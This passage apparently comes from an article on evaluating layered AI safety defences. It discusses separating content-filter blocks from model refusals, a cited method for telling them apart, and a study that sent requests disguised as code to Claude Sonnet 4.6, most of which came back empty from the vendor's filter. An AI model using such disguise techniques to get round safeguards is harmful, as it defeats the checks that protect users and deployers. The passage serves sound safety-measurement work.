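Outside testers can't reliably tell a filter's refusal message from the model's own words. Zhang and colleagues cite a method by Hackett and Garraghan that separates the two using status codes, response times and wording. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed or false identifications, but it requires probing each system first to learn its patterns. Even perfect identification would give outside testers only a block log, which has the same bias toward whichever component acts first.

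A company that deploys someone else's model may have gaps in its records. When Zhang and colleagues sent requests disguised as code to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's interface returned empty responses to between 82% and 93% of them. The researchers attribute these empty responses to Anthropic's own content filter but counted them as refusals in their scoring. A deployer reading its logs could easily credit them to the base model. If the deployer cannot see or switch off the vendor's filter, it should treat the filter and the model as one component.

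Without per-layer records, the deployer has to compare outcomes across configurations, ideally assigned at random. This requires permission to switch components off and many more attempts when breaches are rare, but it directly measures the effect of removing a filter.
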